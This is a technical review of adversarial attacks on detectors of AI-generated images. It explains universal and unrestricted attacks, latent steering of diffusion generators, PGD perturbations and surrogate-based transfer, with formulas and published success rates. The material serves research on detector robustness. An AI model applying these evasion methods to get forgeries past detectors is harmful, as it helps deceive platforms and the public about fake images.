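# Universal Unrestricted Attacks on AI-Generated Image Detectors, Compared with Per-Image Perturbation Attacks

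## What does an AI-generated image detector do, and how is an attack on it scored?

An AI-generated image detector estimates whether a camera or a generative model produced a picture. Social media platforms can use detectors for moderation, and individuals can use them to check suspicious pictures. Researchers have studied how to defeat detectors since about 2020. The best-known attacks add a faint pattern to the pixels of a finished fake, computed separately for each picture. A newer approach changes the generator, the model that makes the images, so that whatever it produces tends to pass as real. This attack is called universal because one change to the generator applies to every image it makes, and unrestricted because nothing limits how much any pixel may change.

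Detectors matter because people often fail to tell AI-generated images from real ones. According to Das, in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, a data insight from the research group Epoch AI, US adults identify images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy depends a good deal on the test. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, found 62% accuracy over some 287,000 judgments in an online quiz. On portraits, which may be an easier subject, the 1,664 participants in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) averaged 85.2%, which still means about one error in seven judgments. Accuracy on portraits also varies with the generator. *Frontier vision-language models have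 overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports human accuracy of 80.4% for ChatGPT-4o's portraits and 88.9% for Imagen 3's.

A detector needs only the image itself. Watermarks and signed metadata would in principle make detection unnecessary, but Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* that they work only if everyone involved adopts the same standard, and that a bad actor can strip them or run a custom generator.

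### Score and threshold

Twitter once verified the account of Andrew Walz, a congressional candidate from Rhode Island whom a 17-year-old had invented. His profile picture was AI-generated, and Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, report that a leading detector of the time rated it 87% fake.

A detector computes a score $f(x)$ for an image $x$, where a higher value means "more likely fake". The operator picks a threshold $\tau$, and the detector labels the image real if $f(x) < \tau$ and fake otherwise. Many studies set $\tau$ at 0.5. Others decide what share of real photographs they are willing to mislabel and choose $\tau$ to match. Carlini and Farid allowed 5%, which they considered high because synthetic images were rare among all images in circulation. For example, if one image in a hundred is fake, a 5% error rate on the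 other 99 yields about five false alarms for every fake caught.

The best threshold also differs from one generator to the next, as Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026) note in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, so an operator who meets images from a new generator has to recalibrate.

### How a generator turns noise into a picture

Most of the generators in the attack studies are latent diffusion models or flow-matching models, which are closely related. They operate on a latent, an array of numbers more compact than the pixel grid. An autoencoder's encoder compresses a picture into a latent, and its decoder expands a latent into a picture.

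In training, developers encode real images and mix each latent with random noise. In the notation of Dehdashtian, Morshed and colleagues (2025), in *PolyJuice Makes It Real*, $z_T$ is the clean latent, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and the mixture at step $t$ is

$$z_t = a_t z_T + b_t \epsilon,$$

where the weights $a_t$ and $b_t$ follow a fixed schedule that runs from almost pure noise to none. A neural network learns to undo the mixing. Generating a new picture then goes as follows:

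1. The program draws a latent of pure noise.
2. The network takes this latent and the text prompt, and outputs an update, which in flow-matching models is an estimated velocity $v_t$: the direction in which the latent should move to become less noisy and fit the prompt better.
3. The program applies the update and returns to step 2 with the new latent.
4. After the last round, the decoder turns the latent into pixels.

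One version of the generator FLUX takes 50 rounds and a faster version takes 4. Between rounds, the latent is an array in memory, so whoever runs the generator can add something to it, and the remaining rounds continue from the altered latent. Steering attacks change the latent in this way. A perturbation attack changes the image after the decoder has finished.

Older generators, called generative adversarial networks (GANs), turn a latent into an image in a single pass. They matter here mainly because many detectors were trained on their output.

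### Where the score comes from

Generators leave faint regularities in their images, which forensic researchers call fingerprints. The obvious way to build a detector is to train a network to separate real images from fake ones. Wang and colleagues did this in 2020 with a standard image-recognition network, 360,000 real pictures and 360,000 fakes from a single GAN, ProGAN. Their detector also worked on images from other GANs, which surprised people in the field.

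It did not carry over to diffusion models. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) found that a network of this design labelled 99.6% of real images correctly but caught only 3% of latent-diffusion fakes. To find out why, they averaged the fine detail of 2,000 images per generator and examined its frequencies. They found a distinct repeating pattern in images from GANs such as StarGAN and CycleGAN, but not in images from the diffusion models they examined. They argue that the network had learned to detect only the GAN pattern, which made "real" a "sink" class for every image without it. Such a detector can miss nearly every fake even without an attack.

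Their remedy was to use features that nobody had trained for the task. CLIP is a model that learned to match pictures with captions on 400 million image-text pairs. Ojha and colleagues left it frozen and trained one linear layer on the 768 numbers it produces for each image. Later papers call this detector UFD or UnivFD. (The "universal" in its name refers to generators, and has nothing to do with universal attacks.) The recipe is still in use. *SSAFE* (2026) applies it to a newer encoder $E$, with the score

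$$h(x) = \sigma(w^\top E(x) + b),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the learned weights and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

CLIP's last layer mostly captures what a picture is about, while earlier layers capture finer detail. Koutlis and Papadopoulos (2024), in *Leveraging Representations from Intermediate Encoder-blocks for Synthetic Image Detection*, therefore used features from all the layers. Their detector, RINE, was on average 10.6 percentage points more accurate than the previous best across 20 test sets. It is less clear what CLIP-based detectors respond to than it was for the GAN-trained networks. Willi and colleagues found that fake scores are higher for clean, carefully composed, polished images than for the messy images typical of ordinary photography. So part of the score seems to track photographic style, which an attacker can change without altering any fingerprint.

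Reconstruction-based detectors take another route, and the simplest of them need no training at all. AEROBLADE, as Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, describe it, passes an image through a generator's own autoencoder and measures how much comes back changed:

$$\Delta(x) = d(x, D(E(x))).$$

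Here $E$ and $D$ are the autoencoder's encoder and decoder, and $d$ is a measure of perceptual difference. A fake from that generator came out of $D$, so the autoencoder reproduces it well, but it may not reproduce a photograph as well. A low error therefore points to a fake, whereas by the usual convention a high score does. HFI, a refinement, subtracts the error on a blurred copy of the image, which reduces the influence of plain backgrounds, and RDD adds a comparison with a rotated copy. DIRE runs the whole diffusion process instead of the autoencoder alone and, unlike these methods, trains a classifier on the differences.

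The strongest published results no longer come from detectors built on CLIP. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) put a linear layer on a newer frozen encoder, DINOv3, and reached 94.0% average accuracy on four collections of pictures from social media and internet forums, compared with 61.7% for UnivFD. They attribute the gain to the many AI-generated images in DINOv3's web-scale training data, but they did not run the controlled experiment that would settle this. The lead may not last, because *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that existing detectors perform worse on images from GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2. Dehdashtian and colleagues and Mavali and colleagues both tested their attacks against UnivFD, so those results describe a detector much less accurate than the current best.

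### What the attacker has access to

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's weights and can use them to compute gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would change the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker has access to neither the weights nor the gradients. Some black-box detectors return the score, while the least informative return only a hard label, "real" or "fake".

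An attacker without access to the detector's gradients can send it many slightly different images and infer from its outputs which changes help. Alternatively, the attacker can compute the attack on a surrogate, a detector they can inspect, and hope that it transfers to the target. The surrogate need not be very accurate. Carlini and Farid trained theirs on a million images with a simplified procedure, and it was good enough for their purpose even though its error rate was about three times the target's.

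These categories fit reconstruction-based detectors poorly. Demchenko and colleagues observe that the autoencoder is effectively the classifier, and that someone who generated an image on their own machine already has that autoencoder, which gives them white-box access.

### Measuring an attack

Suppose a test set has five real photographs and five fakes, and the threshold is 0.5. The real photographs score 0.60, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The table gives invented scores for the fakes before any attack and after each of two different attacks.

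| | Scores of the five fakes | Recall | Success rate | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65, 0.35 | 80% | 20% | 20% | 0.92 |
| Attack A | 0.49, 0.48, 0.47, 0.46, 0.45 | 0% | 100% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Attack B | 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 | 0% | 100% | 20% | 0.40 |

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of fakes that the detector catches, which is four of five before any attack. The attacker's success rate, or the false negative rate, is the share of fakes that the detector misses, so recall and the success rate add up to 100%. The false positive rate is the share of real photographs that the detector calls fake. Here it is one in five, because the detector calls the photograph that scored 0.60 fake. Altering the fakes doesn't change this rate as long as the threshold stays the same.

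AUC (or AUROC) is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real image, so a perfect detector gets 1.0 and random guessing gets 0.5. Five fakes and five photographs make 25 pairs of one fake and one photograph. Before the attack, the fake scores higher in 23 of them, so the AUC is 23/25, or 0.92.

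Attacks A and B have the same success rate, but under attack A the operator could lower the threshold to 0.42 and catch all five fakes without any new false alarms. Under attack B, no threshold in this example flags a larger share of the fakes than of the real photographs. Its AUC of 0.40 is worse than random guessing, because fakes score below real photographs more often than above them. The operator could in theory reverse the labels, but only after learning which images had been attacked, since unattacked fakes would still score high and would then pass as real.

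AUC can also mislead, because a detector with a high AUC may catch few fakes at the threshold an operator needs. Under attack A, the AUC is 0.80, but an operator who tolerates no false alarms has to set the threshold above 0.60 and then catches no fakes. Some studies therefore also report recall at a fixed false positive rate, usually 5%. The two measures can differ widely even without an attack. The four detectors that Mavali and colleagues tested averaged an AUC of 0.875 on clean images but caught only 59.7% of the fakes at a 5% false positive rate.

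Success rates and recall figures can be compared if they use the same threshold, because subtracting either from 100% gives the other. On a test set with equal numbers of real and fake images, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of real images labelled correctly, so a reader can calculate recall from accuracy if the study also gives the false positive rate. An AUC cannot be converted into a success rate, as attacks A and B show, and two AUCs are not always comparable with each other. Mavali and colleagues perturbed fakes to look real and also real images to look fake, while Demchenko and colleagues perturbed only the fakes. Perturbing both groups lowers the AUC further, so a lower AUC in the study by Mavali and colleagues does not necessarily mean a stronger attack.

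Success rates can also mislead, because many fakes pass a detector without any attack. In the tests by Dehdashtian and colleagues, unmodified fakes got past UFD 59.6% of the time and past RINE 53.7% of the time, averaged over three generators and three resolutions. Against UFD, the rate ranged from 12.8% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 at the lowest resolution to 84.0% for the 50-step FLUX at the middle resolution. An attack with an 85% success rate would be a large gain in the Stable Diffusion case but would add only one percentage point in the FLUX case. Mavali and colleagues don't report success rates, arguing that a high rate could reflect either a powerful attack or a weak detector. That objection is fair when a success rate is quoted alone, but it is much weaker when the study also gives the rate for unmodified fakes from the same generator, at the same resolution and threshold.

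## What do "universal" and "unrestricted" mean?

"Universal" and "unrestricted" describe separate properties of an attack. An unrestricted attack can change the pixels by any amount as long as the picture looks realistic, while a restricted attack must stay within a budget for how far the pixels may move. A universal attack uses one computation for all images instead of a new one for each image. An attack can have either property, both or neither.

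Carlini and Farid tried three of the four on one detector, the ProGAN-trained network of Wang and colleagues. In the first attack, they flipped the lowest-order bits of some pixels, a change too small to see, and chose the pixels separately for each image. In the second, they computed a single 24-by-24-pixel patch of visible noise that an attacker can paste onto any fake. The patch cut the AUC from 0.966 to 0.085. In the third, they changed the generator's input instead of the image's pixels. Their generator, StyleGAN, takes one input for high-level attributes such as pose and another for low-level ones such as freckles. They found one low-level input that made the detector classify most images as real, whatever the high-level input was. It cut the AUC from 0.99 to 0.17.

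In the remaining combination, the attacker is not bound by a pixel budget but computes each image separately. Diffusion models have made this common. *TIGA* (2026), for example, describes an attack that queries the detector for its scores during generation and uses them to adjust the remaining steps.

| | One computation serves one image | One computation serves all images |
|---|---|---|
| **Pixel budget** | Flipped bits (Carlini and Farid); imperceptible changes that raise the reconstruction error (Demchenko and colleagues) | Noise patch (Carlini and Farid) |
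| **Only realism** | Guided generation (*TIGA*) | Shared StyleGAN input (Carlini and Farid); steering (Dehdashtian and colleagues) |

The patch fits its cell a little loosely, since its budget limits how many pixels change and not how much each one changes.

### Universal perturbations

Both ideas come from research on ordinary image classifiers, which name the object in a picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one array of pixel changes $v$ that meets two conditions:

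$$\|v\|_p \le \xi, \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mu}\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of natural images and $\hat{k}(x)$ is the label that the classifier gives to image $x$. The norm $\|v\|_p$ measures the size of the change. When $p = \infty$, it is the largest change to any single pixel value. The budget $\xi$ limits this size, and $1-\delta$ is the share of images whose label has to change. With a budget of 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, their perturbations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of new images, depending on the network.

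A universal perturbation in this sense only has to work on most images, so the definition allows some failures. The same is true of every universal attack on detectors.

### Unrestricted examples

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped the pixel budget. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of images that look realistic to people, $o(x)$ the label people would give to $x$, and $f(x)$ the classifier's label. The unrestricted adversarial examples are then

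$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} : o(x) \neq f(x)\},$$

which covers every realistic image that the classifier gets wrong. A perturbation-based example has to meet a further condition: it must lie within a small distance $\epsilon$ of a test image that has the same true label and that the classifier gets right. Perturbation-based examples are therefore a subset of unrestricted ones.

To find unrestricted examples, Song and colleagues searched the latent space of a GAN that generates images of a requested class, such as the digit 3. The search starts from a random latent $z^0$ and adjusts it to minimise a loss with three terms. The first favours images that the classifier under attack mislabels. The second penalises distance from $z^0$, since otherwise every search might end at the same image. The third favours images that a second classifier, trained together with the GAN, labels correctly,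 which helps keep the image a recognisable 3.

That does not guarantee that the result is still a 3. With a small perturbation, researchers can assume that the true label hasn't changed, but a picture made from scratch has no earlier label. So five crowd workers each labelled the image or rejected it as not legitimate, and the majority decided.

The attack defeated defences that come with a mathematical guarantee. For one classifier of handwritten digits, a proof shows that no perturbation of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1, can succeed on more than 5.8% of the training images. Song and colleagues succeeded with 88.8% of their images. The proof still holds because it covers only small pixel changes. All their images fooled the classifier by construction, but the workers did not recognise the other 11.2% as the intended digit. For the digit 1, the success rate was 57.3%.

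The images also weren't fully convincing. In a side-by-side test involving a similar defence, people picked out the synthetic image 76.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were right 92.9% of the time against a perturbation attack strong enough to match the unrestricted attack's success rate.

How realistic an unrestricted adversarial image must be depends partly on the definition. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) count any image with a recognisable class, even an unrealistic one. They fine-tuned a whole GAN against a fixed classifier, and it could then generate adversarial images without further training for each one. This was an early universal unrestricted attack, though it did not target a detector. When they trained a GAN from scratch to make realistic images that also fooled the classifier, the two goals came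 to require nearly opposite changes to the network. Starting from a GAN that already made realistic images reduced this conflict.

### Why drop the pixel budget?

The pixel budget is not a very good measure of what people notice. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, point out that a small norm is enough to keep a change from being noticed but isn't necessary. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel, for example, is hard to see but usually counts as a large change in any of the standard norms.

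That example comes from Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, who also made a more basic objection: real attackers seldom have to hide that they changed anything. They distinguished five kinds of attacker by what each may submit:

- a given image with a change that nobody can detect;
- a given image with any change that preserves its content;
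- any input that does not look suspicious;
- any input with the required content, such as an advertisement;
- any input at all.

They looked for a real product or service where the first rule was realistic and captured the threat, and found no compelling case. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the video or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers design image attachments from scratch. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

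Carlini and Farid applied the argument to detectors. The invented candidate Andrew Walz needed a photorealistic portrait, but any portrait would have done. If a detector catches 90% of fakes, someone who keeps uploading different ones will get one through after ten attempts on average. (This assumes that each fake has the same independent chance of passing and that the site doesn't react to the first nine.)

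They still considered small perturbations worth studying. If an attack succeeds despite this restriction, less restricted attacks should be easier still. Perturbation attacks also have a practical use that Gilmer and colleagues' argument does not affect. Someone who has a finished picture from a closed commercial generator can change its pixels but cannot access the latents it came from.

### The combined problem

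Dehdashtian and colleagues put the two ideas together. They write the generator as $G(z, c)$, which turns a latent $z$ and a text prompt $c$ into an image. The attacker may insert a mapping $h_\Theta$ that changes the latent first. The task is to choose the mapping's parameters $\Theta$ so as to solve

$$\max_{\Theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z),\, c \sim p(c)} \Big[ \mathbb{1}\{ f(G(h_\Theta(z), c)) < \tau \} \Big].$$

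The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the image passes as real and 0 otherwise, so its average over all latents and prompts is the success rate. The attack is universal because the attacker chooses $\Theta$ once, before drawing any latent or prompt. It is unrestricted because the formula contains no original image and no distance from one. The PolyJuice paper adds the condition that the attacker sees only hard labels. PolyJuice's mapping adds a fixed direction to the latent at each of a range of generation steps.

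The formula also has no term for realism or for fit to the prompt. A mapping that turned every latent into the same grey blur would be a perfect solution if the detector called the blur real. This doesn't happen in practice because $G$ was trained to make realistic pictures and a modest change to the latent tends to keep them realistic. Since the formula doesn't enforce realism, Dehdashtian and colleagues measured image quality afterwards. They also argue that unrealistic images that fool the detector are worth finding because they expose a fault in it. That makes sense for someone testing a detector, but a forger needs realistic images.

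### What theory says about the four combinations

With the same allowed changes and the same access to the detector, the best universal attack can never have a higher success rate than the best per-image attack. Let $U$ be the set of allowed changes, and let $s_i(u)$ be 1 if change $u$ gets image $i$ past the detector and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\max_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}_i[s_i(u)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\max_{u \in U} s_i(u)\Big].$$

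The left side is the universal attacker's success rate, and the right side is the per-image attacker's. If $u^*$ is the best universal change, the per-image attacker could use it on every image and would switch only where another change works better. So $s_i(u^*)$ is at most $\max_u s_i(u)$ for each image, and averaging over the images preserves the inequality.

Suppose there are four fakes and three allowed changes. Change A works on the first and second fakes, B on the second and third, and C on the third and fourth. An attacker who picks a change for each image gets all four past the detector, while one who must use the same change on every image gets only two past it. The two attackers' success rates are equal only if a single change works on every fake that at least one change works on.

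*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) contrasts two ways of training a classifier to resist attacks. Standard robust training minimises the average loss when the attacker picks the worst perturbation for each input. The alternative minimises the average loss when the attacker must use the same perturbation for all inputs. The second loss is never larger than the first, because an attacker who can pick a perturbation for each input could also pick the same one every time. Resisting universal attacks is therefore an easier requirement for a classifier to meet.

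In *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*, De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024) tested three per-image attacks and one universal attack on eight detectors, with white-box access and equal pixel budgets. The per-image attacks succeeded every time. The universal attack succeeded less often, but its success rate was always above 70%.

Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, found a wider gap when they confined the changes to a strip along the bottom of the picture and simulated resizing and compression. Against a CLIP-based detector that missed 5.5% of unmodified fakes, a separate perturbation for each image raised the miss rate to 78%, and a shared one to 34.5%. The 78% figure may be unreliable, because they also report 88.5% accuracy under the per-image attack, and a detector that misses 78% of the fakes cannot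 be more than 61% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of real and fake images.

Dropping the pixel budget has the opposite effect from making an attack universal. It adds options to $U$ without removing any, so the maximum over $U$ cannot fall. The per-image unrestricted attack therefore has the highest ceiling of the four attacks, and the universal perturbation has the lowest. Only experiments can rank the other two against a given detector, because a universal unrestricted attack cannot choose a separate change for each image, as a per-image perturbation can, but has a much larger set of changes to choose from.

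Real attacks don't always follow this order, because the inequality compares the best possible attacks, while researchers report the best they found. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for results in which an attacker with more freedom does worse, and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation, such as a search that got stuck. The sets of changes also may not be nested, because a generator cannot produce every pixel pattern that a perturbation attack can.

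An attack's success also depends on the attacker's access to the detector. Dehdashtian and colleagues report that steered images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 got past RINE 99.7% of the time, compared with 32.1% for the better of two versions of a per-image diffusion attack. This does not contradict the inequality, because they computed the per-image attack on a surrogate detector but derived their own directions from RINE's labels.

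### What is special about detectors

Song and colleagues needed crowd workers because a distorted 3 may really have become an 8. Attacks on detectors don't have this problem because an image from a generator is fake however it looks, so every generated image that the detector classifies as real is an error. Researchers can therefore count successes automatically over thousands of images. Human judgement is still useful for checking whether an image is good enough to deceive a person and shows what the attacker asked for, which the success rate doesn't measure.

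An attacker who is free to choose another picture can also simply draw a new random latent for the same prompt, which is itself an unrestricted per-image attack. Even at the 12.8% rate at which unmodified Stable Diffusion 3.5 images passed UFD, about eight draws are enough on average, if each has the same chance. With unlimited draws, the per-image success rate approaches 100% for any prompt whose images pass at all. A universal attack cannot improve on that limit, but it can reduce the number of attempts, which matters if someone wants thousands of images or if each failed upload risks a ban.

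### Universal over what?

In its original sense, "universal" means that a perturbation works across images, not across models, as the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) points out. Working across models is a separate property, usually called transfer, and an attack can have either property without the other. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their perturbations "doubly universal" because they worked to some degree across both images and models. The one they computed for the network VGG-19 changed more than 53% of labels on each of five other networks, but the one for GoogLeNet changed only 39% to 46%.

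With text-to-image generators, there are at least five things an attack might be universal over:

- **Images:** the same change works for any starting latent.
- **Prompts:** a change computed from pictures of animals also works on pictures of people.
- **Resolutions:** a change computed on small images also works on large ones.
- **Generators:** a change computed for one generator also works in another.
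- **Detectors:** a change computed against one detector also fools others.

The formula of Dehdashtian and colleagues covers images and prompts because it averages over both. They also enlarged their directions by interpolation and tested them at higher resolutions. They do not claim universality over generators or detectors, and they compute a new set of directions for each generator-detector pair. Their success against several detectors therefore shows that the method works repeatedly, but not that a single change fools them all.

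Whether an attack is universal over images depends on how much of it stays fixed. In one experiment, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues kept the direction of the perturbation the same for all images but gave each image the smallest strength that fooled the classifier. Dehdashtian and colleagues similarly use the same directions for every caption, but search for the strength and range of steps separately for each caption, with a set number of attempts. By the strict definition, only the directions are universal, and the published success rates depend partly on this search.

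## How well do attacks that perturb one image at a time work?

An attacker who has a detector's weights can get almost any fake past it with small changes to the pixels. Awad, Elhady and colleagues tested three such attacks in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026), using four detectors and images from five generators. Average recall fell to between 0.35% and 2.9%. Without the weights, the attacker has to compute the changes on a surrogate model, and success varies from nearly complete to almost none.

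### Two objectives

One approach looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that takes a fake $x$ across the threshold:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) < \tau.$$

Gradient methods handle a strict condition like this badly, so Carlini and Farid minimised a sum instead:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_2 + c\, f(x+\delta).$$

The constant $c$ sets how much a low score matters compared with a small change. If $c$ is too small, the detector still classifies the image as fake, and if it is too large, the change is larger than necessary. They tuned $c$ for each image, lowering it whenever the attack succeeded and raising it whenever the attack failed.

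The other approach fixes a budget $\epsilon$ in advance and looks for the lowest score within it:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} f(x+\delta).$$

This keeps lowering the score past the threshold, as far as the budget allows, which leaves a margin in case something later raises it again. Most recent studies of detectors use this objective with $p = \infty$, so no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. A common budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness in each colour channel.

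### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to solve the fixed-budget problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it comes close to the worst that any gradient-based attack can do, and it became the standard test of robustness. For an attacker who wants to lower a detector's score, the update rule in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) becomes

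$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{t} - \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f(x^{t}))\big).$$

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient $\nabla f$ and moves every pixel value by the same small step $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the score. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then pulls back any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value.

Suppose an image has just two grey pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255. Let $a$ be the change to the left pixel and $b$ the change to the right one, and let the detector's score be

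$$f = 0.63 + 0.03a + 0.01(b-2)^2.$$

The unaltered image scores 0.67, above the threshold of 0.5, so the detector classifies it as fake. The attacker has a budget of 5 and takes steps of 2.

1. Darkening the left pixel and brightening the right one would both lower the score. The attack moves each by 2, which gives $a=-2$ and $b=2$, and the score falls to 0.57.
2. The right pixel is now at its best value, so its gradient is zero and it stays where it is. The left pixel darkens by another 2, to $a=-4$, and the score falls to 0.51.
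3. The next step would take the left pixel to $a=-6$, which is over the budget. The projection pulls it back to $a=-5$. The score is now 0.48, and the image passes as real.

A single step of 5 would have failed because it would have pushed the right pixel past its best value, to $b=5$, and left the score at 0.57.

The same example shows a weakness of looking for the smallest change, which is that rounding can undo it. The smallest change that reaches the threshold is about $a=-4.42$ and $b=1.49$. But an ordinary image file stores whole numbers, and rounding to $-4$ and $1$ raises the score to 0.52, so the detector classifies the saved image as fake.

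### The first results

Carlini and Farid's first attack made changes so small that saving the image as a PNG file rounded them away. They therefore allowed each pixel value to change by at most 1/255, which amounts to flipping its lowest-order bit, and minimised the number of altered pixels instead of the total size of the change. After each round, they restored the pixels that had changed least, kept them fixed and repeated the attack on the rest.

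Flipping bits in 1% of the pixels, or about 500 per image, got half the fakes past the detector of Wang and colleagues. The share rose to 71.3% with 2% of the pixels and 89.7% with 4%, and nearly all the fakes passed with just under 11%. Under the fixed-budget objective, with every pixel's lowest bit allowed to flip, the detector's AUC fell to 0.0005. The attack also worked against a detector that Frank and colleagues built around the frequency patterns of GAN images. Its recall on ProGAN images fell from 99% to zero once the attack could flip bits in half the pixels.

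Making real photographs look fake was harder. The attack had to change just under 7% of the pixels to get half of the photographs classified as fake, which Carlini and Farid found somewhat surprising. A possible reason is that a detector of this design looks only for a GAN pattern, as Ojha and colleagues later argued. An attacker would then only have to disrupt the pattern to hide a fake, but would have to create it to make a real photograph look fake.

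To simulate an attacker without access to the target detector's weights, Carlini and Farid computed the perturbations on their own surrogate detector, whose AUC was only 0.85. The perturbations cut the surrogate's AUC to 0.003 and the target's from 0.96 to 0.22. They called this the weakest but most realistic of their attacks. It was still a fairly easy test of transfer, because the surrogate and the target were networks of the same family and were both trained on ProGAN images.

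Carlini and Farid estimated that the perturbations needed to fool the detector were about ten times smaller than those needed to fool a classifier that names objects. In one comparison between networks of the same design, they were more than sixteen times smaller. To find out why, they averaged the perturbations for 2,000 StyleGAN images. The average showed a regular grid that lined up with the 8-by-8-pixel blocks of JPEG compression, whereas unrelated patterns would have averaged to something close to a blur. They suspected that the training data contained a JPEG artefact, which would mean that the detector had partly learned to tell how files had been compressed. They hadn't confirmed this, and it could explain the sensitivity only of detectors trained on that data.

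### Attacks guided by frequencies

*Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection* (Diao, Zhai and colleagues, 2024) presents FPBA, an attack designed to make perturbations transfer between detectors that have less in common. Different detectors respond to different frequencies, from broad shapes to fine texture, so a perturbation computed on one may miss what another relies on. FPBA addresses this in two ways.

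The first is to vary the image. FPBA uses a discrete cosine transform to split the image into frequencies, randomly strengthens or weakens each one, and converts the result back to pixels. The surrogate responds to these altered copies much as detectors with different frequency sensitivities would respond to the original. FPBA averages the surrogate's gradients over several copies and adds the gradient for the unaltered image.

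FPBA also varies the surrogate. Diao and colleagues leave the trained network unchanged and attach several small networks to it, drawn from a probability distribution over plausible weights. This lets the attack average the gradient over several slightly different detectors without retraining a large model. The attack takes steps as PGD does. Frequencies guide it, but the limit still applies to pixels and was set at 8/255.

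The main experiment used two surrogates, two sets of images and eight detectors. FPBA changed the verdict on 99.6% of images when the surrogate was also the target, and on 50.5% when the target was a different detector. The figures for plain PGD were 93.1% and 42.1%, so FPBA's more elaborate design improved transfer by only 8.4 percentage points.

These percentages are not success rates in the forger's sense. They combine fakes that passed as real with photographs that the detector came to call fake, and the mixture can mislead in either direction. Diao and colleagues also published separate figures for attacks computed on CNNSpot, their name for the detector design of Wang and colleagues:

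| Target | Verdict changed, all images | Fakes that passed as real | Real photographs called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GramNet | 87.8% | 99.2% | 76.4% |
| LGrad | 50.2% | 85.8% | 14.6% |
| FreqNet | 47.1% | 88.4% | 5.8% |
| UnivFD | 16.6% | 1.7% | 31.5% |

The attack's combined success rate against FreqNet was about half, but nearly nine in ten fakes got through. Very few fakes got past UnivFD, the CLIP-based detector. Diao and colleagues suspect that GramNet, LGrad and FreqNet rely on a narrow set of low-level patterns, which a small perturbation easily disrupts, while UnivFD relies more on the picture's content. They did not explain why UnivFD's classification was harder to change on fakes than on photographs.

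They also found that some older attacks had made detectors look stronger than they were. Those attacks start from the unaltered image, where the detector's gradients can be close to zero and give little guidance, a problem known as gradient masking, whereas PGD starts from a random point within the budget. When Diao and colleagues gave one of the older attacks a random start, its average transfer rate rose from 40.4% to 58.6%.

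### How much depends on the surrogate

UnivFD's result doesn't mean that it can resist perturbations. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attacked a retrained version of UnivFD and six other detectors at a budget of 16/255. Perturbations computed with UnivFD's own weights reduced its AUC to 0.00. The attack perturbed both real and fake images, and an AUC of 0.00 means that their ranking was completely reversed. Perturbations computed on two other detectors that use CLIP cut UnivFD's AUC by 78% and 92%, while those computed on two convolutional networks cut it by less than 10%. One of those networks used Wang and colleagues' design, which was also the starting point for Diao and colleagues' attack on UnivFD.

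An attacker who doesn't know what kind of detector the target is can optimise a perturbation against several kinds at once. Eddoubi and colleagues optimised each perturbation against six of seven detectors, and the AUC of the one left out fell by 55% to 98%, depending on which it was. Random noise within the same limits had far less effect on detection, so the drop comes from the choice of perturbation rather than a general loss of image quality.

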